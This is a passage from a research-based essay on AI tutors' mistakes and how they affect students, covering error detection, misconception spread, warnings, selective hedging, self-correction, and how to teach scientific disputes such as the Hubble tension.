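Students who see the correct answer can check an explanation against it. In Kumar's first experiment, the language model's explanations came with the correct answer. If that was also true in the second, participants could see when a faulty explanation had reached the wrong answer. Students may also learn much from the answer itself. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) reports that novices did not reliably learn more from an explanation of the correct answer than from simply seeing it, and suggests that beginners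 may gain as much by comparing that answer with their own. Kumar and colleagues did find that explanations helped, and the benefit was largest for people who had tried the problem first and so had their own answer to compare.

A correct answer on the screen helps only if students read it. In *Am I Wrong, or Is the Autograder Wrong?*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2023) studied students in an introductory programming course describing in plain English what a piece of code did. An AI grader marked each description right or wrong, then showed model answers and a labeled diagram whichever mark it gave. Wrongly marking a description as right harmed students' learning. Many of these students skimmed or skipped the rest of the feedback, and some who did read it seemed reluctant to admit that they had been wrong.

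When the grader marked a right answer wrong, the harm was less consistent. Students who took part through a survey learned less, but those who explained their thinking to an interviewer did not. Students who are told they are wrong at least have a reason to check their answer, so praising a mistake is probably the more dangerous error.

Prior knowledge also has a mixed effect. Steinbach and colleagues found that learners who knew more were better at recognizing faulty feedback. In the autograder study, however, stronger students were less likely to notice when the grader had accepted a wrong answer, and their results dropped further, possibly because they were more confident in what they had written. The two findings are compatible because knowledge helps students spot errors that contradict what they know, but not errors they share with the tutor.

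The tests also differed. Steinbach and colleagues used the same questions before and after the lessons, so some learners may have improved simply because they had already seen them. This can't fully explain the result, because the group without feedback also saw the questions twice and improved less. But the always-wrong group may have learned to solve those particular problems without getting better at new ones. Kumar's final test used new questions, so it is stronger evidence that people can learn from flawed explanations.

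### How a misconception spreads

Students find many errors about physics easy to believe. In *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, Kulgemeyer and Wittwer (2022) randomly assigned 149 students to watch one of two short videos about force. All were training to be elementary school teachers at a German university, and most had not taken physics in their last three years of school.

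One video correctly explained that a force makes an object accelerate, and that an object with no force on it can keep moving at a constant speed. The other presented two common misconceptions as fact, namely that an object needs a force to keep moving and that it stores this force inside itself. Both used the example of a golf ball that rolls to a stop, which the correct video explained by friction and the other by the ball's stored force running out. The videos had the same narrator and visual style, their scripts were equally easy to read, and each lasted a little over two minutes.

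Before and after watching, the students answered nine multiple-choice questions, each with two correct options and two that fit the misconceptions. The researchers scored correct ideas and misconceptions separately, each from 0 to 1. The students also rated their agreement with statements such as "I understand what force means in physics", from 1 (strongest agreement) to 5 (weakest).

| Video | Misconceptions, before and after | Correct ideas, before and after | Belief that they understood (1 = strongest) |
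|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading (69 students) | 0.34, then 0.65 | 0.48, then 0.50 | 1.66 |
| Correct (80 students) | 0.33, then 0.35 | 0.45, then 0.63 | 1.71 |

Two minutes of confident but misleading teaching nearly doubled the first group's misconception score. Both groups were equally sure that their video was sound and that they had understood it. Kulgemeyer and Wittwer had expected the misleading video to make students more confident, but it didn't. Equal confidence is still a problem, because students couldn't tell from their sense of understanding whether they had learned physics or a mistake. Researchers call this an illusion of understanding.

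The misconception feels right because it fits what people see. When a rider stops pedaling, friction slows the bicycle, but it looks as if the bicycle has used up its force. A cyclist riding at constant speed pedals just hard enough to balance the forces that resist the motion, so the total force on the bicycle is zero, but nobody can see that by watching. Everyday language reinforces the misconception, particularly in German, where people use *Kraft* (force) almost interchangeably with the words for power and energy.

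Students who check only what surprises them will therefore accept this explanation without checking it. They may then see no reason to listen when a teacher gives the correct one. In the study, both groups tended to agree that they had learned enough about force. Kulgemeyer and Wittwer warn that such students might dismiss later lessons as redundant, but their study did not test this.

People can also pass on a misconception. Kulgemeyer and Wittwer cite research in which biology students finished an introductory course more confident but with more misconceptions. The researchers identified the teachers' misconceptions as a possible source. The students in the force experiment were future teachers, so the experimenters afterward told those who had seen the misleading video that it was wrong and taught them the correct explanation.

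Such explanations can still be popular. The German channel simpleclub introduced force in a video by saying that a car "has got a lot of force", which suggests that objects store force. By June 2021 the video had almost 600,000 views, 7,441 likes and 153 dislikes. One viewer commented that it was much better than their teacher's explanation.

An AI tutor could spread a misconception in much the same way, by giving the same wrong explanation to every student who asks. Deutsch and Oca also gave GPT-5.1, which OpenAI has since replaced with stronger models, screenshots of 20 questions from the Force Concept Inventory, a standard test of basic ideas about force and motion. They asked each question 100 times. On two questions the model chose the same wrong answer every time, so a student who asked again to check would have got the same wrong answer.

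A tutor can also leave a student's misconception uncorrected. *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini* (2026) studied children learning to program with Google's Gemini. The tutor missed the child's mistake in 371 of the 555 classroom replies where the child had made one.

The force experiment is limited evidence about tutors. The students took the test straight after watching a video and could not ask questions or look anything up. They may also have trusted the video because researchers had chosen it. Misconceptions about things that people never see, such as atoms, may be less convincing because everyday experience doesn't support them.

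### How many errors get through

Li's 15% gives a rough idea of how many errors students would miss. For a tutor that gives 1,000 answers, the table compares the UK trial's error rate of 0.14% with an assumed rate of 5% for a weaker tutor.

| Error rate | Wrong answers | Caught by students | Uncaught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14% | 1.4 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 5% | 50 | 7.5 | 42.5 |

If the weaker tutor's accuracy stayed the same, students would have to catch almost 98% of its mistakes to leave only 1.2 uncaught. Even the engineering students, who knew they were looking for errors, caught only 92%. They would have missed four of the tutor's mistakes and rejected about 200 correct answers.

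The true detection rate will vary with the subject and the kind of error. Students would catch more than 15% of obvious slips, but they may catch a smaller share of errors of any kind when the tutor is very accurate, because they would get used to it being right.

These results mostly favor error prevention. When students miss most errors, making the tutor more accurate protects them much better than relying on them to check. The results also support the concern about beginners that motivates the settled-science-first approach, since people who knew little statistics lost the most in Li's experiment. They support the doubt-as-lesson approach only when the errors are conspicuous or students know to look for them, as with incorrect worked examples.

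In these learning experiments, Li, Steinbach and Kumar did not compare errors the tutor had flagged as doubtful with errors it had stated as fact, and the case for having a tutor say how confident it is depends on that comparison. Li's participants had a textbook and a search engine, and more of them might have used these if the tutor had said "I'm not sure about this" at the right moment.

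## Whether warnings, hedges and corrections help

An AI tutor can warn learners before a lesson that it might be wrong, hedge its answers, or correct its mistakes afterwards. General warnings before a lesson do little to help people catch errors. Hedging every answer makes learners more cautious, but doesn't show them which answers to check. Hedging only the doubtful answers should work better, though there is little evidence from students yet. People seem to keep more trust in a chatbot that corrects its own mistakes than in one that somebody else corrects.

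### Warnings before the lesson

In *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, Nagashima, Hladký and Rief tested a warning on 252 seventh-graders at a school in Tokyo in fall 2025. The students practiced solving pairs of equations with software in which a cartoon fox called Maddox gave hints and feedback. Twelve students in each of seven classes saw a pop-up, three times in all, warning that Maddox "can make mistakes" and telling them to think critically about the guidance. The other students saw a pop-up that only asked them to read Maddox's messages carefully.

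The warned students asked for an average of 1.09 hints per step, against 0.75 in the other group. If the warning made no difference, a gap that large would turn up by chance about one time in 50 (p = .02). The two groups made errors at about the same rate and showed no clear difference in how long they spent on each step.

It's unclear whether asking for more hints is a good thing. Nagashima and colleagues suggest that the warned students may have questioned Maddox's guidance or become more aware of their own uncertainty. But some may have just clicked through hints to get to the answer. The extra hints also came from Maddox, the fox they had just read a warning about, so the students weren't checking its guidance against an independent source.

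Maddox made no mistakes, because the researchers had written all the hints in advance. This ensured that both groups got identical help, but it means the experiment can't show whether the warning helps students catch errors. It also can't show whether they learned more, because many students missed the final test when classes were canceled, and the researchers did not report the scores.

Other researchers have tested warnings on AI systems that do make mistakes. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed experiments on how people use AI advice and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one, medical students used ChatGPT to help with diagnoses. Some saw the standard notice that it can make mistakes, but the notice made no clear difference to how they used its advice. In another, an intervention focused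 on sources made people more skeptical of AI in general without clearly reducing the influence of the false claims they read.

One reason may be that people already know what these warnings say. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 US adults, 70% of whom said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. About three-quarters of those who answered a question about checking said they check its output at least some of the time. They may have overstated how often they check, since some participants in Yazan's study checked nothing. When Kelley and colleagues had people mark the parts of sample messages that they liked or disliked, people disliked general warnings and responded better to advice to check the results.

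A disclaimer can increase trust. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), some participants took a disclaimer on AI information as a sign of honesty. One said it made the AI seem aware of its limitations, and felt more confident in the information because of it. Participants rated the influence of AI, financial and medical disclaimers almost identically, at 3.24, 3.27 and 3.23. When the AI disclaimer was a banner at the top of the page, the rating was 3.11, practically the same as the 3.12 from people who saw no disclaimer. Regular users may have stopped noticing such banners.

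Advance warnings look more promising when they are specific. Blanchard and colleagues report that, in three kinds of task, descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail helped people verify errors and rely on the system more appropriately.

Suppose a physics tutor gets 10 answers in 100 wrong, and six of those errors are among the 20 answers that involve converting units. If the tutor warns students to check its unit conversions, it directs them to answers of which 30% are wrong, compared with 5% of the other 80. To write such a warning, designers have to measure where the tutor fails, and measure again whenever they change the underlying model.

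### Hedging every answer

A warning inside an answer reaches students as they decide whether to believe the answer. In *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, Bo, Kumar and colleagues tested such warnings with 199 students in a database course at a Canadian university in spring 2024. The students answered a difficult question alone and could then revise their answers with help from a tutor built on GPT-4, which OpenAI has long since replaced. For some students, chosen at random, the tutor ended every reply with a reminder such as "Remember to double-check your analysis for accuracy."

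The tutor was bad at this question. Students' scores fell by an average of 0.10 out of 1 after they consulted it, while their confidence in their answers rose by almost a point on a seven-point scale. Scores fell by 0.05 among students who saw the reminders and by 0.14 among the others. That difference would be a useful improvement, but it falls just short of statistical significance (p = .06). Students who saw the reminders also wrote slightly longer messages to the tutor, perhaps because they took more care to explain what they meant.

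The tutor's advice was mostly misleading, so anything that made students ignore it would have helped. On a question the tutor could answer correctly, the same reminder might have lowered their marks. Bo and colleagues also warn that such reminders may lose their effect over time.

Li and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot that expressed uncertainty in every answer with science and technology learners. The learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on their learning were mixed. The researchers concluded that designers need to make the hedges more credible and keep learners engaged with the material even when they stop using the chatbot.

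Suppose a tutor gives 100 answers, 10 of them wrong, and a student accepts 90% of its answers, right or wrong. The student accepts 9 wrong answers and 81 right ones. If hedging every answer lowers the student's acceptance rate to 70%, the student accepts 7 wrong answers and 63 right ones. The hedges prevent two errors but also lead the student to reject 18 more correct answers, which leaves the student worse off unless they find those answers elsewhere.

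Li's team also tested a chatbot that gave shorter answers. Learners were better at spotting its errors of logic, perhaps because a gap in the reasoning is easier to see in a short answer. But they didn't consult other resources any more often, and some errors can only be found that way. For example, a student who reads that water is densest at 0°C can't tell from the answer alone that the right figure is about 4°C.

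### Hedging only the doubtful answers

As the earlier comparison of three tutors showed, expressing the same confidence in every answer doesn't help students find the wrong answers. Hedging every answer may still remind students that the tutor can make mistakes, but one warning at the start could do that.

Now suppose a tutor gets 10 of 100 answers wrong and hedges selectively. It hedges 8 of the 10 wrong answers and 9 of the 90 right ones.

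| | Wrong | Right | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 8 | 9 | 47% |
| Not hedged | 2 | 81 | 2.4% |
| All answers | 10 | 90 | 10% |

A student who checks the 17 hedged answers will check 8 of the 10 errors, while checking 17 answers at random would cover only 1.7 on average. Hedges also help a student who never checks. If that student accepts 70% of hedged answers and 90% of the rest, they accept 1.6 fewer errors and only 1.8 fewer correct answers than they would without the hedges.

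The value of a hedge depends on how much more often it appears on wrong answers than on right ones. Suppose 10% of an AI's answers are wrong, and it hedges on 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. The odds that an answer is wrong are 1 to 9 before the student sees a hedge. Hedges are eight times as common on wrong answers, so a hedge raises those odds to 8 to 9, a 47% chance of error. A hedge that appears on every answer leaves the odds unchanged.

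With a more accurate tutor, the same multiplier means that a smaller share of hedged answers is wrong. If only 1% of all answers are wrong, the odds of an error rise from 1:99 to 8:99 when the tutor hedges, so 7.5% of the hedged answers are wrong. "I'm really not sure about this" would be far too strong for those answers, and "worth a quick check" would be closer.

Selective hedging also has a risk. Students who learn that the tutor flags its doubts have good reason to trust whatever it says plainly, so the two unhedged wrong answers may do more harm than they otherwise would.

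Some evidence suggests that people respond to selective signals of uncertainty. Blanchard and colleagues cite research in which matching a model's explanations to its internal confidence narrowed the gap between how confident users were and how accurate the model was. They also say that highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer has changed what people do. But Li's chatbot and Bo's tutor hedged everything, so the experiments with them don't show how students would respond to selective hedging. Selective hedging would also require a model that can identify its own doubtful answers, an ability developers can train only to some extent.

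A hedge is more useful if the AI also says where to check the answer. According to Blanchard and colleagues, citing sources is associated with less reliance on wrong answers, while explanations alone can make people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Students in Bo's experiment asked for references to the textbook or the course material, and one wanted a percentage confidence for each answer. A chemistry tutor might say, "Ethanol boils at about 78°C. I'm less sure of its density, so check that in your data booklet."

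Not every student wants to check the tutor's answers. One of Bo's students wanted a guarantee that the tutor would be responsible for any mistakes it caused in graded work. This is reasonable, especially from a beginner. A hedge leaves the checking to the student, who may be less able to do it than the tutor, and that is a strong argument for having the designers check the answer first.

### What "likely" means to a reader

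OpenAI wants its models to express doubt in words unless people ask for percentages, so students need to understand those words as the tutor uses them. *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (Kejriwal, 2026) gives the example of a model that uses "likely" for an 80% chance, while a human reader takes it to mean about 65%.

*An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) compared the probabilities that GPT-4, now an old model, gave for 17 phrases with those from a survey of 123 people. The typical answers for "likely" were 15 percentage points apart. GPT-4 differed detectably from people on 12 of the phrases but agreed with them on "about even", "highly likely" and "almost certain".

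More recent models interpret expressions of probability more as people do. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, to give probabilities for 11 expressions and compared the results with averages from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did and gave mostly similar numbers, though they tended to rate both "likely" and "unlikely" as more probable than people do. The biggest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for the models and 37% for people. Since people also disagree with each other about "possible", a tutor would do well to avoid it.

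Petridis and colleagues also tested whether each model used probability words consistently. They gave it a number, asked for a matching word, and then asked separately what number that word meant. GPT-5.5's answers were within 4.5 points of the original number on average. Four models, all small, were off by more than 26 points, slightly worse than if they had answered "50" every time. A school that runs its tutor on a small, cheap model can't assume that the tutor uses "probably" consistently.

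Even if a model and a student agree that "likely" means 75%, the model may use the word for answers that are right only half the time. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, tested this by prompting two older models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1, to hedge their answers to test questions. They then gave each hedge the probability people usually attach to it and checked whether the more confident answers were more often right.

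The models' hedges separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of the eight combinations of model and test. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's wording was a better guide to which answers were right than two standard statistical measures of a model's uncertainty. On grade-school math problems, however, its wording was worse than chance.

Duan and colleagues propose working out from a model's past answers what each phrase means when that model uses it. A tutor's designers could then translate the model's phrases into ones that match its accuracy. If answers that the model calls "very likely" are right only 60% of the time, the tutor could show "I think so, but check this" instead. The designers would probably need a separate translation for each subject, since Liu and Cohan found that a model's hedges can change meaning from one kind of task to another.

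In the table above, 53% of the hedged answers were right. Calling those answers "likely" would overstate their reliability, even to a student who takes the word to mean a 65% chance of being right. It would be more honest for the AI to say "This could easily be wrong."

### Correcting a mistake afterwards

An AI tutor will sometimes give students wrong answers without a hedge, and the tutor or its designers may discover the errors only later. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) compared three ways of correcting a chatbot's mistake. In their study, 120 adults talked to Drew, a friendly chatbot that made small talk and then stated a common health misconception, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. For a third of the participants, Drew corrected the mistake later in the conversation. Another third read a correction on a web page, and the rest got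 it from an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry.

The three methods were about equally good at changing people's minds, but they affected Drew's reputation differently. Participants rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.59 out of 7 when the correction came from Drew, compared with 4.79 when it came from Dr. Kerry and 4.76 when it came from the web page. Ratings of Drew's expertise followed the same pattern. Several participants said that the self-correction made Drew seem honest. People who felt closer to Drew changed their beliefs more, but only when Drew corrected the mistake.

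Every participant got a correction, so the experiment can't show whether Drew would have kept more trust by staying silent. It also covered one mistake in one short conversation, and a tutor that has to correct itself every week may do worse. Sen and Lee cite research on robots in which apologies, explanations and promises didn't fully restore trust after repeated failures. Trust rose above its original level when the system was shown to have improved.

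More trust isn't always better, either. Drew had just given people false health information, and someone who trusts Drew more for admitting it may be less careful with the next claim. The participant who was reassured by an AI disclaimer made a similar mistake. A tutor's willingness to admit errors is some evidence of honesty, but a student also needs to know how often the tutor is wrong.

A correction can also confuse students. One student in Bo's experiment complained that the tutor "told me one thing then corrected itself" and said they were no longer sure what to believe. Without a reason to prefer the second answer, a student has two conflicting statements from the same source.

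Withdrawing a claim may not be enough. People tend to keep reasoning from a claim after they have accepted that it is false, especially when they have no other explanation for what it explained. Psychologists call this "continued influence". Science educators address a similar problem with refutation texts, which state a misconception, say explicitly that it is wrong and explain the correct idea.

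In memory experiments, people who learned the right answers to factual questions often fixed their most confident errors more readily than their guesses. Psychologists call this the hypercorrection effect. One explanation is that the surprise of being wrong makes people pay attention. But students may have built other beliefs on a misconception about force or melting, so a tutor shouldn't rely on surprise alone.

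### A model correction

Suppose a tutor has told a student that a skater's weight melts the ice, and a later check shows that this was wrong. The tutor could say:

> "I told you earlier that ice is slippery because a skater's weight melts it. That was wrong. Pressure does lower the melting point of ice, but a skier would have to weigh thousands of kilograms to melt the surface that way. Ice is slippery because it has a thin watery film on its surface. Physicists still disagree about why the film forms. Because of my mistake, I also marked your answer to question 3 right when it wasn't, so we'll go back to it after this question. A flat shoe puts much less pressure on the ice than a skate does. If pressure made the film, what would you expect when you walk on ice in flat shoes?"

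The tutor makes the correction itself, as Drew did, and repeats the exact claim it is withdrawing. If it said only that some earlier answers may have been inaccurate, the student wouldn't know which ones to doubt, which is also the problem with a constant hedge.

"That was wrong" is blunt because physicists have settled this point. A softer phrase such as "that may not be the full picture" would suggest that the original explanation was still partly acceptable. The sentence about pressure gives the student a reason to believe the new answer over the old one, and it keeps what was true in the original explanation. Without that sentence, a student who later reads that pressure lowers the melting point of ice might decide that the tutor was right the first time.

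The film gives the student a replacement for the old explanation, and the tutor is open about what physicists haven't settled. In *AI Is Trained to Avoid These 3 Words*, Wineburg and Ziv (2025) argue that "I don't know" is essential to learning, and they worry about the kind of thinking that chatbots model for students. Their article is an opinion piece and doesn't test what students learn.

The tutor goes back to question 3 because its mistake also affected how it marked the student's work. The autograder study suggested that students have little reason to revisit an answer marked correct, so the tutor has to point out the mistake.

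The question about shoes tests whether the correction has worked. A student who still believes in pressure melting should predict that flat shoes won't slip, and anyone who has walked on an icy sidewalk knows that they do. Drew corrected people in a similar way, by asking for their reasoning, challenging it with evidence and inviting them to reflect.

The message contains no apology. A brief "sorry" would do no harm, but the student gains more from seeing the tutor repair the damage. Other students may have heard the same wrong explanation. A teacher would struggle to remember everyone they had told, but a tutor's designers can search its records and have it correct the mistake at the start of each affected student's next session. A notice on a website isn't a good substitute. The web page in Sen and Lee's experiment changed people's minds, but the researchers made sure participants read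 it.

A tutor also shouldn't retract an answer just because it has doubts or a student objects. If it retracted all 17 hedged answers in the earlier example, it would withdraw nine correct ones. When it only doubts an answer, it could say "I'm no longer sure about what I told you about friction, so let's check it together", and retract the answer only if the check shows it was wrong.

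## How to teach findings that scientists dispute

Before describing a scientific dispute, an AI tutor has to work out whether scientists disagree, because people argue about many questions that researchers settled decades ago.

### Four kinds of disagreement

Scientists accept that smoking causes lung cancer and build on that finding, so it is settled. They still dispute how much harm forty years of vaping does, because nobody has vaped for that long and researchers have to extrapolate from shorter studies. Tobacco companies, which had cigarettes to sell, manufactured a dispute by arguing that the health effects of smoking were uncertain when the evidence didn't justify that doubt. Whether governments should ban cigarettes is a dispute about values. People could agree on every medical fact and still disagree about a ban, because some care more about health and others about personal freedom.

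| A student asks | Kind of question | What the tutor should do |
|---|---|---|
| Does smoking cause lung cancer? | Settled finding | Say yes and explain how researchers found out |
| How harmful is forty years of vaping? | Live dispute | Describe the evidence and what would settle the question |
| Didn't some experts say smoking was safe? | Manufactured dispute | Give the settled answer, then explain who raised the doubt and why |
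| Should the government ban cigarettes? | Dispute about values | Supply the facts, set out the arguments and leave the choice to the student |

If the tutor presents "two sides" on whether smoking causes cancer, it creates false balance, and the student may think that experts are evenly split. Treating a question of values as a scientific one is also a mistake. A tutor that uses only cancer statistics to answer whether smoking should be banned has assumed that health matters most.

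One clue that a dispute is genuine is that the rivals agree on how to settle it, which a cigarette company disputing the harms of smoking would be unlikely to do. Cosmologists, for example, disagree about how fast the universe is expanding. *The Local Distance Network* (Casertano, Anand and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop in Bern in March 2025 to which the organizers invited about 40 experts, including competing groups. The experts voted on which methods to rely on before they calculated anything, and they planned to publish whatever the result. If a group declined to take part, they used its published data anyway.

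A language model can mistake a well-funded campaign against a finding for a real scientific dispute, because it learns from text and the campaign can produce as much text as a real dispute. Designers can reduce the risk by having the tutor consult recent reviews and consensus reports before it tells a student that scientists disagree.

### Whether admitting doubt costs trust

Some teachers and scientists worry that people who hear about uncertainty will stop trusting science. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in five experiments, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text containing a number, such as an estimate that 1,484,000 people in the UK were unemployed. Some saw only the estimate. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying that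 there was some uncertainty and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. The table shows their average ratings on a seven-point scale.

| Version | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate and range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate and vague sentence | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range did not clearly change either rating, but the vague sentence lowered trust in the number by one point. A reader told only that a figure "could be somewhat higher or lower" has to guess whether it is off by 1% or 50%. The range shows that the error is probably no more than about 5%.

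Across the first four experiments, ranges lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and vague sentences lowered it by 0.55. In one experiment, about immigration, people's opinions on the subject affected how much they trusted the figure but not how they reacted to the uncertainty. The fifth experiment ran on the live BBC News website with 1,531 readers, and a range around the unemployment rate had no detectable effect on their trust.

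Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found much the same with 10,519 people in 12 countries. Everyone read that about 17% of people in their seventies who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Adding a wide range ("range between 10% and 34%") lowered trust in the figure by only 0.15 points out of seven and had no clear effect on trust in the people who produced it. Adding a vague sentence about the uncertainty instead lowered trust in the figure by 0.26 points and trust in its producers by 0.12.

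Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026) combined 28 studies in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* and found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source. Most of the studies used fictitious communicators, though, so students might react differently to a tutor they use every day.

Telling people that experts disagree seems riskier than giving them a range. Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, looked at 48 experiments and found that most of the damage to credibility and belief came from presenting uncertainty as disagreement or conflict. They found no positive effects of disagreement and no negative effects of numerical ranges or probabilities, though Kerr's much larger experiment found that ranges had a slight negative effect. Guo, Liu and Chen (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis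 Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, combined 43 articles and also found that disagreement had a negative effect, but it was small (0.12 standard deviations).

How a tutor describes the disagreement also matters. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* cites research on how people react to experts who discuss a possible link between aluminium and Alzheimer's disease. People found the experts less credible when half said studies showed a link and half denied it than when all agreed that the answer was uncertain.

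A tutor could say "physicists agree that they don't yet know why the watery film on ice forms" instead of "physicists disagree about why the film forms". That is honest only if physicists with rival explanations accept that the question is open. If each group is sure that it is right, the tutor should say so, even if that makes the physicists less credible.

A fall in trust isn't always bad. Van der Bles and colleagues point out that people who hadn't realized a number was uncertain have good reason to trust it less once they know. The experiments tested adults reading a few sentences of news, so they can't show whether a 12-year-old who hears about a dispute will understand the rest of the lesson.

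### How language models overstate findings

A tutor may lose the uncertainty in a study by summarizing it. Peters and Chin-Yee, in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared language models' summaries with the original scientific texts. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B drew broader conclusions than the originals in 26% to 73% of cases. Newer models tended to do worse than earlier ones. Stronger models have since overtaken all three, so those rates may no longer hold.

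The researchers also compared the models' summaries with summaries written by people, and the odds of a broad generalization were 4.85 times as high for the models. That result is easy to overstate, because odds are not probabilities. If people overgeneralized in 10% of their summaries, for example, the models would do so in about 35%, which is 3.5 times as often.

Telling a model to be accurate doesn't stop it from overgeneralizing. According to Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*, the chatbots were twice as likely to overgeneralize when the prompt asked for accuracy as when it asked for a simple summary. Peters told the site that generalization "can seem benign, or even helpful" until you notice that the meaning has changed.

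Scientists often write sentences such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events", which don't specify how many people benefit or which ones. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli et al., 2025) found that the public, scientists and language models interpret such sentences differently. A cardiologist may read the sentence about statins as describing an average effect in certain patients, while a student may think that statins protect everyone who takes them. The tutor can prevent this misunderstanding by using the past tense and naming the people studied, as in "in trials with people at high risk of heart disease, statins reduced the number of heart attacks".

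A tutor can hide a dispute by dropping one word. Casertano and colleagues conclude that astronomers have robustly determined the *local* expansion rate, which they measure from stars and galaxies. If a tutor shortens this to "astronomers have robustly determined the expansion rate", the student won't learn that a different method gives a different answer.

### Questions that are no longer open

A tutor can also tell students that a question is open after somebody has answered it. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, which are whole numbers greater than 1 that are divisible only by 1 and themselves. A formula estimates how many primes lie below a given number. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) explains that the hypothesis tightly limits how far the estimate can be from the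 true count.

On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof found with the company's AI model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which computers can check mathematical arguments. The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several proof-checkers had verified every step.

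*AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) covered the announcement on the Friday it came out, under the line "Huge news, if true." That hedge was sensible at the time but was out of date by the next day.

A tutor built on Claude Fable 5.1, whose reliable knowledge ends in June 2026, would probably call the hypothesis unproved unless it searched. It would make the same mistake about the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best solutions to certain hard problems. OpenAI released an AI proof of that conjecture in October 2026, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse*. The tutor might even tell a student who had read the news that they were wrong.

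The tutor would also have no reason to sound doubtful, since "nobody has proved the Riemann hypothesis" had been true for 167 years. Retraining may not fully fix the problem, because so much older text describes the hypothesis as unsolved. The study of Vietnam's provinces found that a model can learn about a change and still give the old answer to a plain question.

A tutor should search before it tells a student that a question is open. If it can't search, it can date the claim: "This was still unproved in June 2026, when my information ends." Few school lessons include such claims, so this would add few searches.

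A finding can also lose its support after it is published. *Communicating the Value and Values of Science*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a paper by the Japanese researcher Haruko Obokata that scientists began to question online soon after it appeared. Her institute found her guilty of misconduct within three months, and the journal Nature retracted the paper within seven. A model trained between publication and retraction could have taught students a result that no longer had any support.

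### The expansion rate of the universe

Astronomers agree that the universe is expanding and that the expansion is speeding up. Reuters' *Yes, the universe’s expansion is still accelerating, researchers say* (2026) describes a new analysis of exploding stars that in June confirmed the acceleration. But astronomers disagree about the current rate of expansion, called the Hubble constant. It measures how much faster galaxies recede for each additional megaparsec (about 3.3 million light-years) of distance.

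One method measures the distances to galaxies and how fast they are receding. Astronomers find nearby distances by geometry and use them to work out the true brightness of certain pulsating stars. Those stars give the distances to galaxies where a particular kind of supernova has exploded, and the supernovae, which are much brighter, give the distances to galaxies farther away. The other method uses the oldest light in the universe, released about 380,000 years after the Big Bang, and the standard model of cosmology to predict today's expansion rate.

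Casertano and colleagues got 73.50 ± 0.81 kilometres per second per megaparsec for the universe's expansion rate from local measurements, compared with 67.24 ± 0.35 from the oldest light. The gap is 6.26 and the combined uncertainty is √(0.81² + 0.35²), or about 0.88, so the gap is 7.1 times the uncertainty. If both uncertainties are right, chance alone would produce a gap that big only about once in a trillion tries.

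That practically rules out chance, but not a mistake that nobody has included in the uncertainties. Casertano and colleagues looked for one by leaving out one type of star at a time, which barely changed the result. If there is no such mistake, the standard model is missing something. Jia, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *A Review on Resolving the Hubble Tension via Late-Universe Physics*, lean toward new physics, though people who review possible new physics are probably more inclined than most to believe it exists.

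The latest independent measurement, 71.1 give or take about 2.4, falls between the two. In *TDCOSMO 2026*, Birrer, Cappellari and colleagues (2026) studied 11 quasars, very bright centers of distant galaxies. A galaxy in front of each quasar bends its light into several images. When the quasar flickers, the images flicker at different times, and the delay helps to reveal the distances involved. The researchers say that their result isn't precise enough to settle the dispute alone, and that theorists have no agreed way to change the standard model.

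### Teaching the dispute at 12, 17 and university

A tutor could tell a 12-year-old:

> "Space is stretching, so distant galaxies are moving away from us. For every extra 3.3 million light-years of distance, they move away about 70 kilometres per second faster. Astronomers work out that number in two ways. One gives about 67 and the other about 73, and astronomers are trying to find out why the results differ."

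"About 70" is within 5% of both answers, so it is a fair simplification whichever is right. If the child asks how two careful methods could disagree, the tutor could compare them to predicting an adult's height and measuring it. A doctor uses a toddler's growth chart to predict an adult height of 167 cm, but the adult turns out to be 182 cm tall. Either somebody misread the tape measure or the chart left something out.

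Saying "scientists aren't sure how fast the universe is expanding" would be worse. In the experiments, vague statements like that reduced trust the most, and a child might conclude that scientists aren't sure the universe is expanding at all.

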